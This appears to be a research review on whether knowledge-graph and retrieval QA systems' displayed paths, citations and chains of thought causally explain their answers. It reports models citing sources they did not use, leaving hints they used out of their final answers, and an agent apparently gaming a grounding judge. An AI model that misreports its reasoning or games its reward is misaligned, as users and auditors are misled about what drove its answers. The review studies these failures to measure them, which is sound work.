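Shapley credit is clearly better than deletion for setting payments because it avoids underpaying the owners of duplicate data. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers two copyright owners whose data are duplicates. Removing either one's data barely affects the model, so a deletion test would pay both owners almost nothing, even if the model depended heavily on the content.

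However, a half is not very informative about what happened in one run. The path gets a half if the model copied the answer from it, if the model ignored it, or if both sources contributed. It also gets a half in a case that the table leaves out, where the model takes the director's name from the path and the nationality from memory. The model needs both sources in that case, but only one in the first row.

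The calculation also requires $v(\{P\})$, the answer from the path with memory switched off. Nobody can obtain this from an ordinary deployed model because, as Trinh and colleagues point out, deleting text from a prompt does not delete what the model has learned. When they trained a model on some of the documents, the scores from three deletion-based methods shifted downwards. A low score can therefore mean either that a document was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents.

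### Backup causes

Philosophers have studied this problem with a story about two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. The usual test for a cause, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, asks whether the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown her rock. Billy's rock would still have shattered it, so the test fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

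Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, solves the problem by adding the intermediate events to the description. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause by the same test, because if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, the bottle shatters whatever Billy does.

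Deleting a path from the prompt can let the model answer from memory instead, just as removing Suzy's throw lets Billy's rock land. If the model copied "Lebanese" from the path and did not use its memory, the right experiment would delete the path while keeping the memory unused. An auditor who can change only the prompt can't do this, because it requires finding the memory process inside the model and keeping it inactive.

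Some evidence suggests that retrieved text can suppress memory in this way. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which six models did not use the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases once the prompt contained other text, even irrelevant text. But *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), which tested knowledge graphs, found no suppression in two of its six models and concluded that it isn't an inherent effect of structured context. Memory may or may not have been suppressed when the system answered the *Kafr Kasem* question.

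Both sources could also have contributed at once. Halpern's example is a forest fire in which lightning struck and someone dropped a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. In the simplest description of this case, his definition counts the lightning and the match together as a cause, and each of them as only part of a cause. If both had been needed, each would have been a cause by itself. His definition therefore distinguishes the two cases, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each event in both.

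Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to the parts of a neural network. Researchers had already seen preemption there, where some components take over when others are disabled. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model, and notes that the effects of several components often add up, so each makes a measurable difference. The effects of a path and memory may add up in the same way. If deleting the path lowers the probability of "Lebanese" from 0.97 to 0.90, the path had an effect even though the answer stayed the same. Where the system provides probabilities, an auditor should therefore record them along with the answers.

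### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

An auditor can also change the nationality triple to (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Egyptian) instead of deleting it. If the model then answers "Egyptian", that answer is very unlikely to have come from memory. The method goes back at least to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), which replaced the answer in a text passage with another entity and counted how often models kept the original answer.

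This test is the most useful one for the editor who wants to correct a wrong triple, because it makes the same kind of change as a correction would. It also fits Halpern's definition, under which something is a but-for cause if *some* alternative to it would have changed the outcome. If replacing "Lebanese" with "Egyptian" in the path would have changed the answer "Lebanese", then "Lebanese" in the path was a cause of that answer, even if deleting the triple would have had no effect.

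That verdict may still mislead a user. A model could answer from memory whenever the path agrees with it and follow the path only when they disagree. It would pass the replacement test every time, because a conflicting path would override its memory, but its answer in the original run would have come from memory.

Real models seem to process prompts that contradict their memory somewhat differently from prompts that agree with it. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) tests steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards its memory or the prompt. It compares directions derived from prompts that contradicted the model's memory, agreed with it or were irrelevant. The directions were similar, with cosines of 0.875 to 0.899, but those from prompts that contradicted memory had stronger effects. On one benchmark, such a direction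 raised the share of memory-based answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, compared with 72.6% for a direction from prompts that agreed.

This suggests that much of the mechanism is shared, so a replacement test is relevant to the original run. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the prompt and the model's memory changes slightly. Some of these heads promote what is in the prompt, and others promote what is in the model's memory.

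The outcome also depends on which false value the auditor chooses. In the 2021 experiments, when the original answer was a number and the replacement was a word or name, the model kept the original at least 83% of the time. Those models were much older than today's, but a current model may also reject an absurd replacement even if it would have relied on a plausible one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites later work in which models followed the prompt 96% of the time when the false evidence was fluent and coherent.

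A false claim fits the rest of a graph only if related triples are changed too. If the prompt still gives Alaouié's birthplace as Arnoun in Lebanon, a model that answers "Lebanese" might be relying on that triple rather than on memory. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* offers a useful variation because its experiment replaces whole subgraphs rather than single triples.

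### The same fact in several places

A second copy of a fact in the prompt can hide the effect of a deletion, just as memory can. The best measurements so far concern long visual documents, such as reports with charts, rather than knowledge graphs. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report in which a chart shows that 92% of a group of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The same number appears in the text on that page, and in both a chart and a sentence on a later page, so a model can still find it if someone covers the first chart.

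Yuan and colleagues tested four models on questions of this kind, with at least one copy always present. When they covered only the place that the benchmark lists as the source, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had identified, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, the answer stayed correct when they covered the listed source alone but became wrong when they covered all the copies. Under a standard deletion test, that source would have counted as unnecessary, although the model needed the fact it contained.

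The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the percentages apply only where copies exist. In one of the two benchmarks Yuan and colleagues examined, about a fifth of the questions had a copy outside the listed source. The share was 54% for questions about financial reports, which often state the same figure in several tables.

A prompt built from a knowledge graph could easily contain copies of a fact too. The nationality might appear in a triple and again in the sentence that software extracted it from, "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director". Some graphs also store a relation in both directions. An auditor should find all the copies and delete them together. If the answer then changes, it depended on the fact, but this doesn't show which copy the model used.

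Scoring methods run into the same difficulty. Yuan and colleagues applied ContextCite, which deletes blocks of text at random to estimate each block's influence. When a fact had copies, the listed source received about a third of its normal score, while all the copies together received roughly that normal score. It therefore makes sense to add up the scores of all the copies before judging whether a fact mattered, although the total will leave out any copy in the model's weights, which has no score.

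### Causal facts are not causal explanations

The word "causal" also appears in the names of systems that retrieve facts *about* causes. *CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph from a user's documents and finds the parts that match the question. A language model identifies chains of cause and effect in those parts and summarizes them. A model then writes the answer from a prompt containing the question and the summary.

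Suppose such a system tells a user that a drought raised bread prices, and displays the chain "drought, poor harvest, higher wheat prices, higher bread prices". The chain describes how one event led to another, but it doesn't show what caused the model's answer. The model could have produced that answer from general knowledge about droughts. To find out, an auditor would have to delete or replace the chain, as with the two triples about a film director.

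Wang and colleagues report that their system scored 78 out of 100 for "answer faithfulness", higher than the four systems they compared it with. The score measures whether the answer is factually consistent with the reference documents, which this report calls support. They also report how much relevant material the system retrieved and how precisely it selected that material. None of these measures tests whether the model relied on the causal summary when it wrote the answer.

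## Experiments on citations and narrated reasoning

Much of the controlled evidence on whether a model names the source it used concerns citations of text passages, not graph paths. It is still relevant to the *Kafr Kasem* display because in some systems the model itself writes or selects the path, much as it would choose a passage to cite.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. They gave the model five passages for each question from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test has three steps.

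1. The model answers a question and cites passages for particular phrases in its answer.
2. The researchers copy one cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, onto the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its prompt, and the researchers check whether it now cites that passage for the phrase.

One such phrase is "Emperor Penguin", from an answer about the world's biggest penguin. An unrelated passage that ends with those two words still contains no information about which penguin is biggest, so a model that cites passages for their content should not cite it.

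Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the reruns in which the original statement appeared again, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. For random passages, the researchers set up 1,344 reruns. The original statement appeared again in 936 of them, and the model cited the altered passage in 116 of those.

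The gap between 12% and 57% suggests that shared wording is only part of the reason, and that the model is much readier to cite a passage on the right topic. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the random passage was an extra one, while the other altered passages replaced their originals.)

Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that models post-rationalize up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation under one condition, not the share of ordinary citations that name the wrong source. They also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted phrase.

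### Subtracting a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that missing control. They ran each prompt with and without the planted words and subtracted one citation rate from the other:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was much smaller than Command R+. It had to answer from five passages and end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted four consecutive words from a sentence, found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original sentence, and checked which passage it cited.

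| Dataset | Planted in a relevant but uncited passage | Planted in a random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the model always chose its most probable next token, it repeated its original answer and citation. For random passages, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2% across all the models they tested (17 citations in 7,625 runs).

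The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. With the planted words, it cited them in 79% to 90% of cases, counting citations anywhere in the new answer. Those figures alone would suggest frequent post-rationalization, but the attributable rate was negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When the researchers counted only citations for the matching sentence, the rate was between 11% and 20%, though three of the four samples were small. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement itself, so this artefact doesn't necessarily explain their 55%.

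Khan and Bhuyan also stopped requiring the planted words to reappear in the new answer. The same words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even without planting, so their presence does not show that the planting had an effect.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards final answers that match a reference. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch were statistically indistinguishable from it, and R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The result makes sense, because an agent with the right answer and the wrong citation still gets the full reward. However, they gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search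 as they normally do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the questions in one dataset.

The 57% and 14% rates aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't show progress. Because Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, it could cite the altered passage and still keep the original citation. The Qwen model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation, which made its test harder to fail. The studies also used different prompts and different rules for choosing the planted words, and only Wallat and colleagues excluded answers in which the statement didn't reappear. Even within the Qwen study, the rate varied fivefold between datasets, so no single figure describes how a model cites.

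### What a moved citation proves

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that contains this fact. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

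The new citation is almost certainly wrong, since the added text ends before it mentions the role. But the experiment doesn't show where the model got "Heath Ledger". The model may have produced the name from memory both times, or it may have taken the name from the correct passage both times and attached the wrong number in the second run. The changed citation therefore can't establish post-rationalization in the sense used here, which requires that the answer came from memory.

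It also doesn't show that the original citation was wrong. Khan and Bhuyan write that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but they measured how often they could move a citation by planting words. A citation that is easy to move may still have been accurate before the words were planted.

They acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may instead just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words now appear there. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result. The explanation is weak for the Ledger example, but better where the planted words happen to state a complete fact.

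The test does show that surface wording can determine which passage is cited. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides some support from inside a model. It found that whether Llama-3.1-8B cites depends largely on matching names in the document and the question, in a process partly separate from producing the answer. To test whether the answer came from memory, an auditor could replace Ledger's name in the right passage with another actor's. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited that passage, the citation would be a clear case of post-rationalization.

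### What search agents write between searches

A search agent usually leaves a longer account of its work than a citation does, because it writes a short passage of reasoning, called a thought, before each query and before its answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, part of the VERITAS project, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the parts of this account fit together. A language model judged whether each query followed from the thought before it and whether each thought properly used the information just retrieved. A text search checked whether the final answer appeared in the last thought.

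The table gives their results for four agents with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions.

| Agent | Query follows from thought | Thought uses retrieved information | Answer appears in last thought | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 82% | 56% | 77% | 43% |
| Search-R1 with a reward for correct format | 83% | 24% | 12% | 44% |
| ReSearch | 81% | 59% | 91% | 41% |
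| DeSA | 26% | 16% | 49% | 42% |

For Search-R1 and ReSearch, queries mostly matched the stated reasons for them. The connection between the retrieved information and the next thought was the weakest. The agents were almost equally accurate despite very different scores for their reasoning, and the most accurate one rarely mentioned its answer in its last thought. Xu and colleagues found that this agent tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. Its last thought was therefore often a plan for another search, and the answer must have come from something the thought didn't mention, either the retrieved text or the model's memory.

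These scores measure consistency between pieces of text. Xu and colleagues didn't edit the thoughts to see whether the answers changed, so a high score isn't evidence of causal faithfulness. A thought can agree with a retrieved passage even though the fact came from the model's training. A low score is ambiguous too, because some agents went straight to the next query without commenting on the last result but may still have used it.

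Xu and colleagues also trained Search-R1 with an added reward for thoughts that use the retrieved information. Averaged over seven datasets, its score for using that information in its thoughts rose from 0.61 to 0.70, and its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, the score reached 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3%. They suspect the agent had learned to score well with the judge in ways that interfered with finding answers. Auditors should therefore be careful with systems trained to produce well-grounded explanations, because the explanations may have improved more than the agent's use of evidence.

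### Does written reasoning determine the answer?

Researchers have studied this question most closely for chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model generates its answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the prompt can also affect the answer without going through the written reasoning.

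Researchers often look for the shortcut by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and a causally faithful account would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites tests from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own test of 12 open-weight reasoning models found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

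By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that they suppress the acknowledgment, though a short answer may leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. A displayed path would have a similar gap if it left out a retrieved triple that influenced the answer.

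Other experiments edit the reasoning itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led the model Gemma-2-9B to correct answers. They inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%, so its answers depended more on the written steps when the task was harder for it. The differences between datasets in the kinds of error inserted don't explain this pattern, because changing a number made 64.5% of answers wrong on hard multi-step arithmetic, compared with 3.9% on the school problems.

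In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters through a series of swaps between four boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Capable models did no better than chance on four or more swaps when they had to answer immediately, without writing. When Xin replaced one written arrangement with a false one, Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters carried the error through to the answer 97% to 100% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 models did so only 16% to 18% of the time, mostly because they couldn't track the boxes reliably.

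These results are consistent with each other if a model relies on its written steps when it has no easier way to get the answer. For factual questions, the easier way is often memory. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a classifier to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their internal activity. On exam questions that mainly require recall, it could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, well before a reader of the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the classifier's and reader's predictions improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar difference when they inserted flawed steps into a smaller model's reasoning about safety. The effect on the internal activity of that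 model, Qwen3-4B, soon faded in easy cases but lasted in hard ones.

Jia and Mu caution that if an answer changes when the text is edited, the text constrains the answer but may still poorly describe the computation that produced it. A model could also ignore a false step that someone else inserted even though it had used the true step it originally wrote, just as it could use a path but fall back on memory after an auditor deletes it.

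The choice of test cases affects these figures too. Jia and Mu began only with correct answers, and Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how that can bias a result. Let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is correct, and let $A$ be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit. Keeping only the correct answers shifts the measured average of $A$ by

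$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}.$$

If a model answers correctly and responds properly to edits on easy problems, the covariance between the two is positive, and the result for correct answers alone is too high. Pan and Pan measured a shift of 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3 on arithmetic problems. An auditor who tests paths only when the answer is correct could get a similarly inflated result.

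Reading the text closely can't make up for missing experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) estimated the importance of each reasoning step by having a model continue from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model wonders at two steps whether it has made an error. The two steps look almost the same, but one had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps by their text did better than a simple baseline but missed much of the difference in the steps' importance. A judge trained for the task did fairly well on wrong answers and poorly on correct ones.

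### Paths that a model writes or selects

A path written by a model has a fixed structure, unlike most chains of thought. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on such structures in *Breaking the Chain*, although they didn't use knowledge graphs. They had 12 models write checklists, table queries or records of a program's steps, and then give a final decision that should follow from this text by a fixed rule. They then edited what each model had written and asked it for the decision again.

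On a fact-checking task, decisions agreed with the models' own checklists about 72% of the time. Only about 49% of cases passed the stricter test, which required the decision to agree with the original checklist and then also follow the edited one. The gap was widest for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, when it had to predict a program's output. Its answer matched its written record of the program's steps in 74% of cases, but it passed the stricter test in only 16%. The program was still in the model's input, so the model could work out the output directly, just as a model that has memorized Alaouié's nationality can answer without using the path it has just written.

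Edits that introduced an error changed decisions more reliably than edits that corrected one, which suggests that fixing a path may not reliably repair an answer. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers could make corrections only where a model had already made a mistake, and those cases may have been harder. When the model passed its checklist or query to a software tool that worked out the decision, most of the problem disappeared. Stronger instructions to the model helped only a little.

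When a model writes a path before it answers, the path's influence therefore depends mainly on whether the model could answer without it. A model can recall the nationality of a well-known director, so the path may have little influence on that answer even if it is correct and written first. The model has fewer other ways to answer a question about obscure people that takes several hops.

If the model selects the path after it has answered, the citation experiments are a better guide. The model could choose a triple because it contains the word "Lebanese", whether or not it used the triple to answer. An auditor could test this by adding (another director, nationality, Lebanese) to the prompt and checking whether the model displays it. As in Khan and Bhuyan's study, the auditor would also need to know how often the model displays an irrelevant triple of the same kind without the matching word.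 The rates for text passages can't predict the result, because a graph prompt may already contain dozens of short triples that share the same names.

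## Experiments that remove, isolate or falsify graph evidence

In experiments on knowledge graphs, several teams have deleted the evidence, deleted everything except the evidence, or replaced the right answer with a false one, then checked whether the system's answer changed.

### Removing what an agent cited

Terrenzi and colleagues came closest to testing whether a displayed path explains an answer. They changed the graph based on what an agent had cited, then ran the agent again.

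The experiment started with 30 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-hop question benchmark. Twelve had one clear chain of evidence, twelve came with paragraphs that suggested plausible wrong routes, and six required a comparison between entities. The graph built from the accompanying paragraphs had 1,815 entities and 1,692 relationships, with text passages attached. The agent ran on Mistral-Small-4 and had tools for finding entities, listing their neighbours and reading passages. Dropping the five questions the model had answered correctly without retrieval left 25.

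The experiment tested three versions of the agent and a simple GraphRAG system that retrieved once and answered from a single prompt. The unconstrained agent could cite anything. If the "visited-only" agent cited an entity it hadn't visited, the software rejected the citations and made it try again. The "evidence-first" agent had to submit its evidence for checking before it could answer. The unconstrained agent visited an average of 11.9 entities per question and cited 1.9. The other two agents had similar averages.

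For each question, they made three pairs of changes to the graph:

- They deleted the cited entities, or a random set of the same size as a control.
- They deleted everything except the cited entities, or kept the whole graph but blocked the passages attached to uncited entities.
- They deleted the entities that the agent had visited but not cited, or only hid those entities' passages and descriptions.

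The table gives the accuracy after each change. The brackets show how many right answers became wrong, and how many wrong answers became right.

| Change to the graph | Unconstrained agent | Evidence-first agent | Visited-only agent | Simple GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Cited entities deleted | 36% (−13, +3) | 32% (−13, +1) | 40% (−11, +3) | 28% (−10, +2) |
| Random entities deleted | 84% (−1, +3) | 76% (−3.7, +2.7) | 80% (−2.3, +4.3) | 59% (−4.3, +4) |
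| Only cited entities kept | 68% (−5, +3) | 28% (−13, +0) | 24% (−13, +1) | 48% (−3, +0) |
| Whole graph kept, only cited passages readable | 72% (−1, +0) | 60% (−5, +0) | 64% (−3, +1) | 60% (−0, +0) |
| Visited but uncited entities deleted | 68% (−2, +0) | 68% (−5, +2) | 60% (−5, +2) | 56% (−1, +0) |
| Visited but uncited entities hidden | 72% (−3, +2) | 60% (−8, +3) | 52% (−6, +1) | 40% (−9, +4) |

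The random row appears to average three random deletions, since it contains fractions. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that cited entities are often necessary for the answer but not sufficient, because the answer also depends on the rest of the agent's route through the graph.

### Which of these findings hold up

Two findings are fairly well supported. Deleting the cited entities did more damage than deleting random ones, and the two agents with citation rules could not reproduce their answers from the cited entities alone. There is only weak evidence that the unconstrained agent's citations were incomplete or that visited but uncited entities mattered.

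With 25 questions, one answer changes accuracy by four percentage points. Terrenzi and colleagues don't report rerunning the agents on an unchanged graph, so it isn't clear how often the answers would have changed anyway. Random deletion changed 31% of outputs for both the unconstrained and evidence-first agents, 36% for the visited-only agent and 53% for the simple system. It also raised the unconstrained agent's accuracy by eight points, as large a change as the fall when only the cited entities remained.

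Comparing losses with gains is one way to allow for this noise. If a deletion had no real effect, right answers should become wrong about as often as wrong answers become right. When Terrenzi and colleagues deleted the cited entities, the unconstrained agent lost 13 right answers and gained 3. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.2% for the evidence-first agent's split and 6% for the visited-only agent's. Deleting cited entities also changed a larger share of the agents' outputs than random deletion did, by 32 to 45 percentage points.

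However, this may say little about whether the citations picked out the right facts. For the Kafr Kasem question, an agent that cites two entities would probably cite the film and its director. Deleting the film removes the place where the search starts, which a random deletion rarely does, and almost any system that used the graph would then struggle. A better control would delete uncited entities equally close to the question. (It is also unclear what the random control removed, because Terrenzi and colleagues describe it once as text passages and once as entities.)

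The agents still answered 32% to 40% of the questions correctly after losing their cited entities, which shows that those entities weren't necessary for the correct answers in the new run. Terrenzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the citations were not sufficient, but testing sufficiency requires keeping only the cited entities.

The unconstrained agent did well on that test. With about two of the 1,815 entities remaining, it kept 14 of its 19 correct answers and gained 3 others. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, but a difference of 5 losses to 3 gains could easily be due to chance, so the drop is weak evidence that its citations left anything out.

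The agents with citation rules each lost 13 correct answers and gained none or one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Terrenzi and colleagues attribute this to "traversal context", the information an agent picks up as it explores. But deleting an entity also deletes its relationships, which are themselves facts. If an agent cited the film and the director but not the entity "Lebanese", this test would delete the nationality triple. Losing that main fact would be enough to explain the agent's failure, without any subtler influence. In the version that kept the whole graph and blocked only uncited passages, accuracy recovered to 60% and 64%, as this explanation predicts.

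It doesn't explain why the unconstrained agent, which cited about as many entities, lost so much less. The citation checks may work badly in a nearly empty graph. Knowing how the failed runs ended would help settle this, but Terrenzi and colleagues don't report it.

Deleting the visited but uncited entities lowered the unconstrained agent's score from 76% to 68%, a difference of two answers. Across all four systems, the deletion lost 13 right answers and gained 4, which may indicate a small effect. But the systems answered the same questions, so the four results aren't independent. The deletion also removed about ten entities per question for the unconstrained agent, while the random control removed about two.

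Terrenzi and colleagues reran the agent after each change, so their results show what the agent needs in a new run rather than what it used in the original run. The agent may have ignored a cited entity when it first answered and needed it only in the new run, after taking a different route.

### Planting false answers in the graph

Replacing the right answer in a graph with a false one helps separate the graph's influence from that of the model's memory. Dell'Oro used this method on 1,462 WebQSP questions in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 master's thesis from Milan. Each question had its own graph, averaging about 1,400 nodes, and Dell'Oro replaced the right answer everywhere it occurred in that graph.

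The replacements had four degrees of strangeness. The instructions for creating them use Benjamin Franklin as an example:

- *slight*: a similar name, such as Thomas Washington;
- *significant*: a name from another country or period, such as Yi Zhou;
- *comical*: a joke name, such as Benjamjam Franklerford;
- *incomprehensible*: a meaningless string of eight characters.

Dell'Oro shifted years by 3, 30 or 100 and multiplied other numbers by 1.5, 3 or 50. An answer counted as "adherent" if it matched the false value, "resistant" if it matched the true one, and "incorrect" otherwise.

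Dell'Oro compared Reasoning on Graphs and Think-on-Graph with Graph-Constrained Reasoning, in which a model writes paths but the software blocks any path that isn't in the graph. GPT-4.1-nano wrote the final answers to all the questions. The larger GPT-4.1 answered only 86 of them, so its results are much less precise.

The most useful results come from questions that GPT-4.1-nano had answered correctly without a graph and for which the system had retrieved a suitable path to the false answer. The model then had a true answer in memory and a false one in its prompt.

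| Replacement | Graph-Constrained Reasoning: false answer | Graph-Constrained Reasoning: true answer | Reasoning on Graphs: false answer | Reasoning on Graphs: true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 72% | 11% | 57% | 26% |
| Significant | 59% | 13% | 46% | 24% |
| Comical | 69% | 12% | 50% | 31% |
| Incomprehensible | 28% | 28% | 8% | 50% |

Excluding the meaningless strings, the model gave the false answer in most cases with Graph-Constrained Reasoning and in about half with Reasoning on Graphs. When it did, the path very probably determined what it wrote. Retrieved paths can therefore control an answer even when the model could otherwise answer correctly.

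But in 11% to 31% of these cases, the model had a path to a false answer and wrote the true one, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer "based solely on the reasoning paths" and a warning that the answer might look wrong. The true answer most likely came from the model's memory, although the model could sometimes have inferred it from nearby facts that Dell'Oro hadn't changed.

These percentages apply only to paths that conflict with the model's memory. The model also departs from the path for reasons other than memory. With the first three kinds of replacement, 17% to 30% of answers matched neither the true nor the false value, compared with 5% and 7% on the unaltered graphs. The model also didn't follow the path more often on questions it had got wrong without a graph. With Graph-Constrained Reasoning, it gave the false answer to 67%, 58% and 66% of those questions for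 the first three kinds of replacement, slightly less often than on questions it had got right without a graph.

This last comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the model could answer some of the questions it was counted as failing without a graph. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the answers marked wrong without a graph and found that 44 were correct but had been mismarked because the benchmark's answer list was incomplete or out of date.

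Dell'Oro found that Graph-Constrained Reasoning was about 15 points more adherent on average than Reasoning on Graphs, but the constraint was not the only difference between the systems. Graph-Constrained Reasoning generated ten paths per question, while Reasoning on Graphs generated up to three plans. Their final prompts also ordered the paths and instructions differently. Any of these differences could affect how often the model follows a path.

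The names in the graph also influenced which paths Graph-Constrained Reasoning retrieved. On the original graphs, it found at least one correct path for 95% of questions. This fell to 85% when meaningless strings replaced the names of the answers. Reasoning on Graphs stayed at 87% throughout, because its plans contain relations but no names. A model that writes entity names into a path may therefore be biased towards names that make plausible answers, and that bias would already have influenced the evidence.

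Think-on-Graph mostly failed in this setup. It found no path for about 77% of questions with GPT-4.1-nano and about half with GPT-4.1, and Dell'Oro left it out of the main comparison. When it found a path in an altered graph, it gave the false answer at most 7% of the time and the true answer 29% to 49% of the time. This is partly to be expected, because its prompt invites the model to use its own knowledge. But even on unaltered graphs, it was right only 29% and 45% of the time when it found a path, so something in the setup probably wasn't working.

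### Deleting triples under three systems

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, deleted triples from Freebase to test how well Reasoning on Graphs, Think-on-Graph and G-Retriever handle gaps in a graph. The experiment also measures how much these systems depend on particular paths.

They either deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the graph's triples at random, or found the shortest paths between the entity in a question and its answer, chose one at random, and deleted one triple from it. They also ran each system without any retrieval.

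The table shows the results on WebQSP. Accuracy here means the average share of a question's correct answers that appear in the output. The last column is the accuracy lost when a path is broken, divided by the accuracy lost when the whole graph is removed.

| System | Full graph | 20% deleted at random | One path broken | No retrieval | Share of the graph's benefit lost with one path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
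| Reasoning on Graphs | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% | 43% |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% | 62% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% | 17% |

Deleting one well-chosen triple per question harmed all three systems more than deleting a fifth of the graph. The shares in the last column were lower on ComplexWebQuestions, at 21%, 30% and 9%.

Zhou and colleagues infer that the systems often rely on specific paths and make poor use of alternatives. This is reasonable on average, but the figures don't show how many individual answers depended on a path. The researchers chose one of the shortest paths at random, so they may have broken one that the system hadn't used. Many questions also have several correct answers, and breaking the path to one can leave the others reachable. Both problems would make the dependence look weaker than it is, and the model's memory can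 also hide it.

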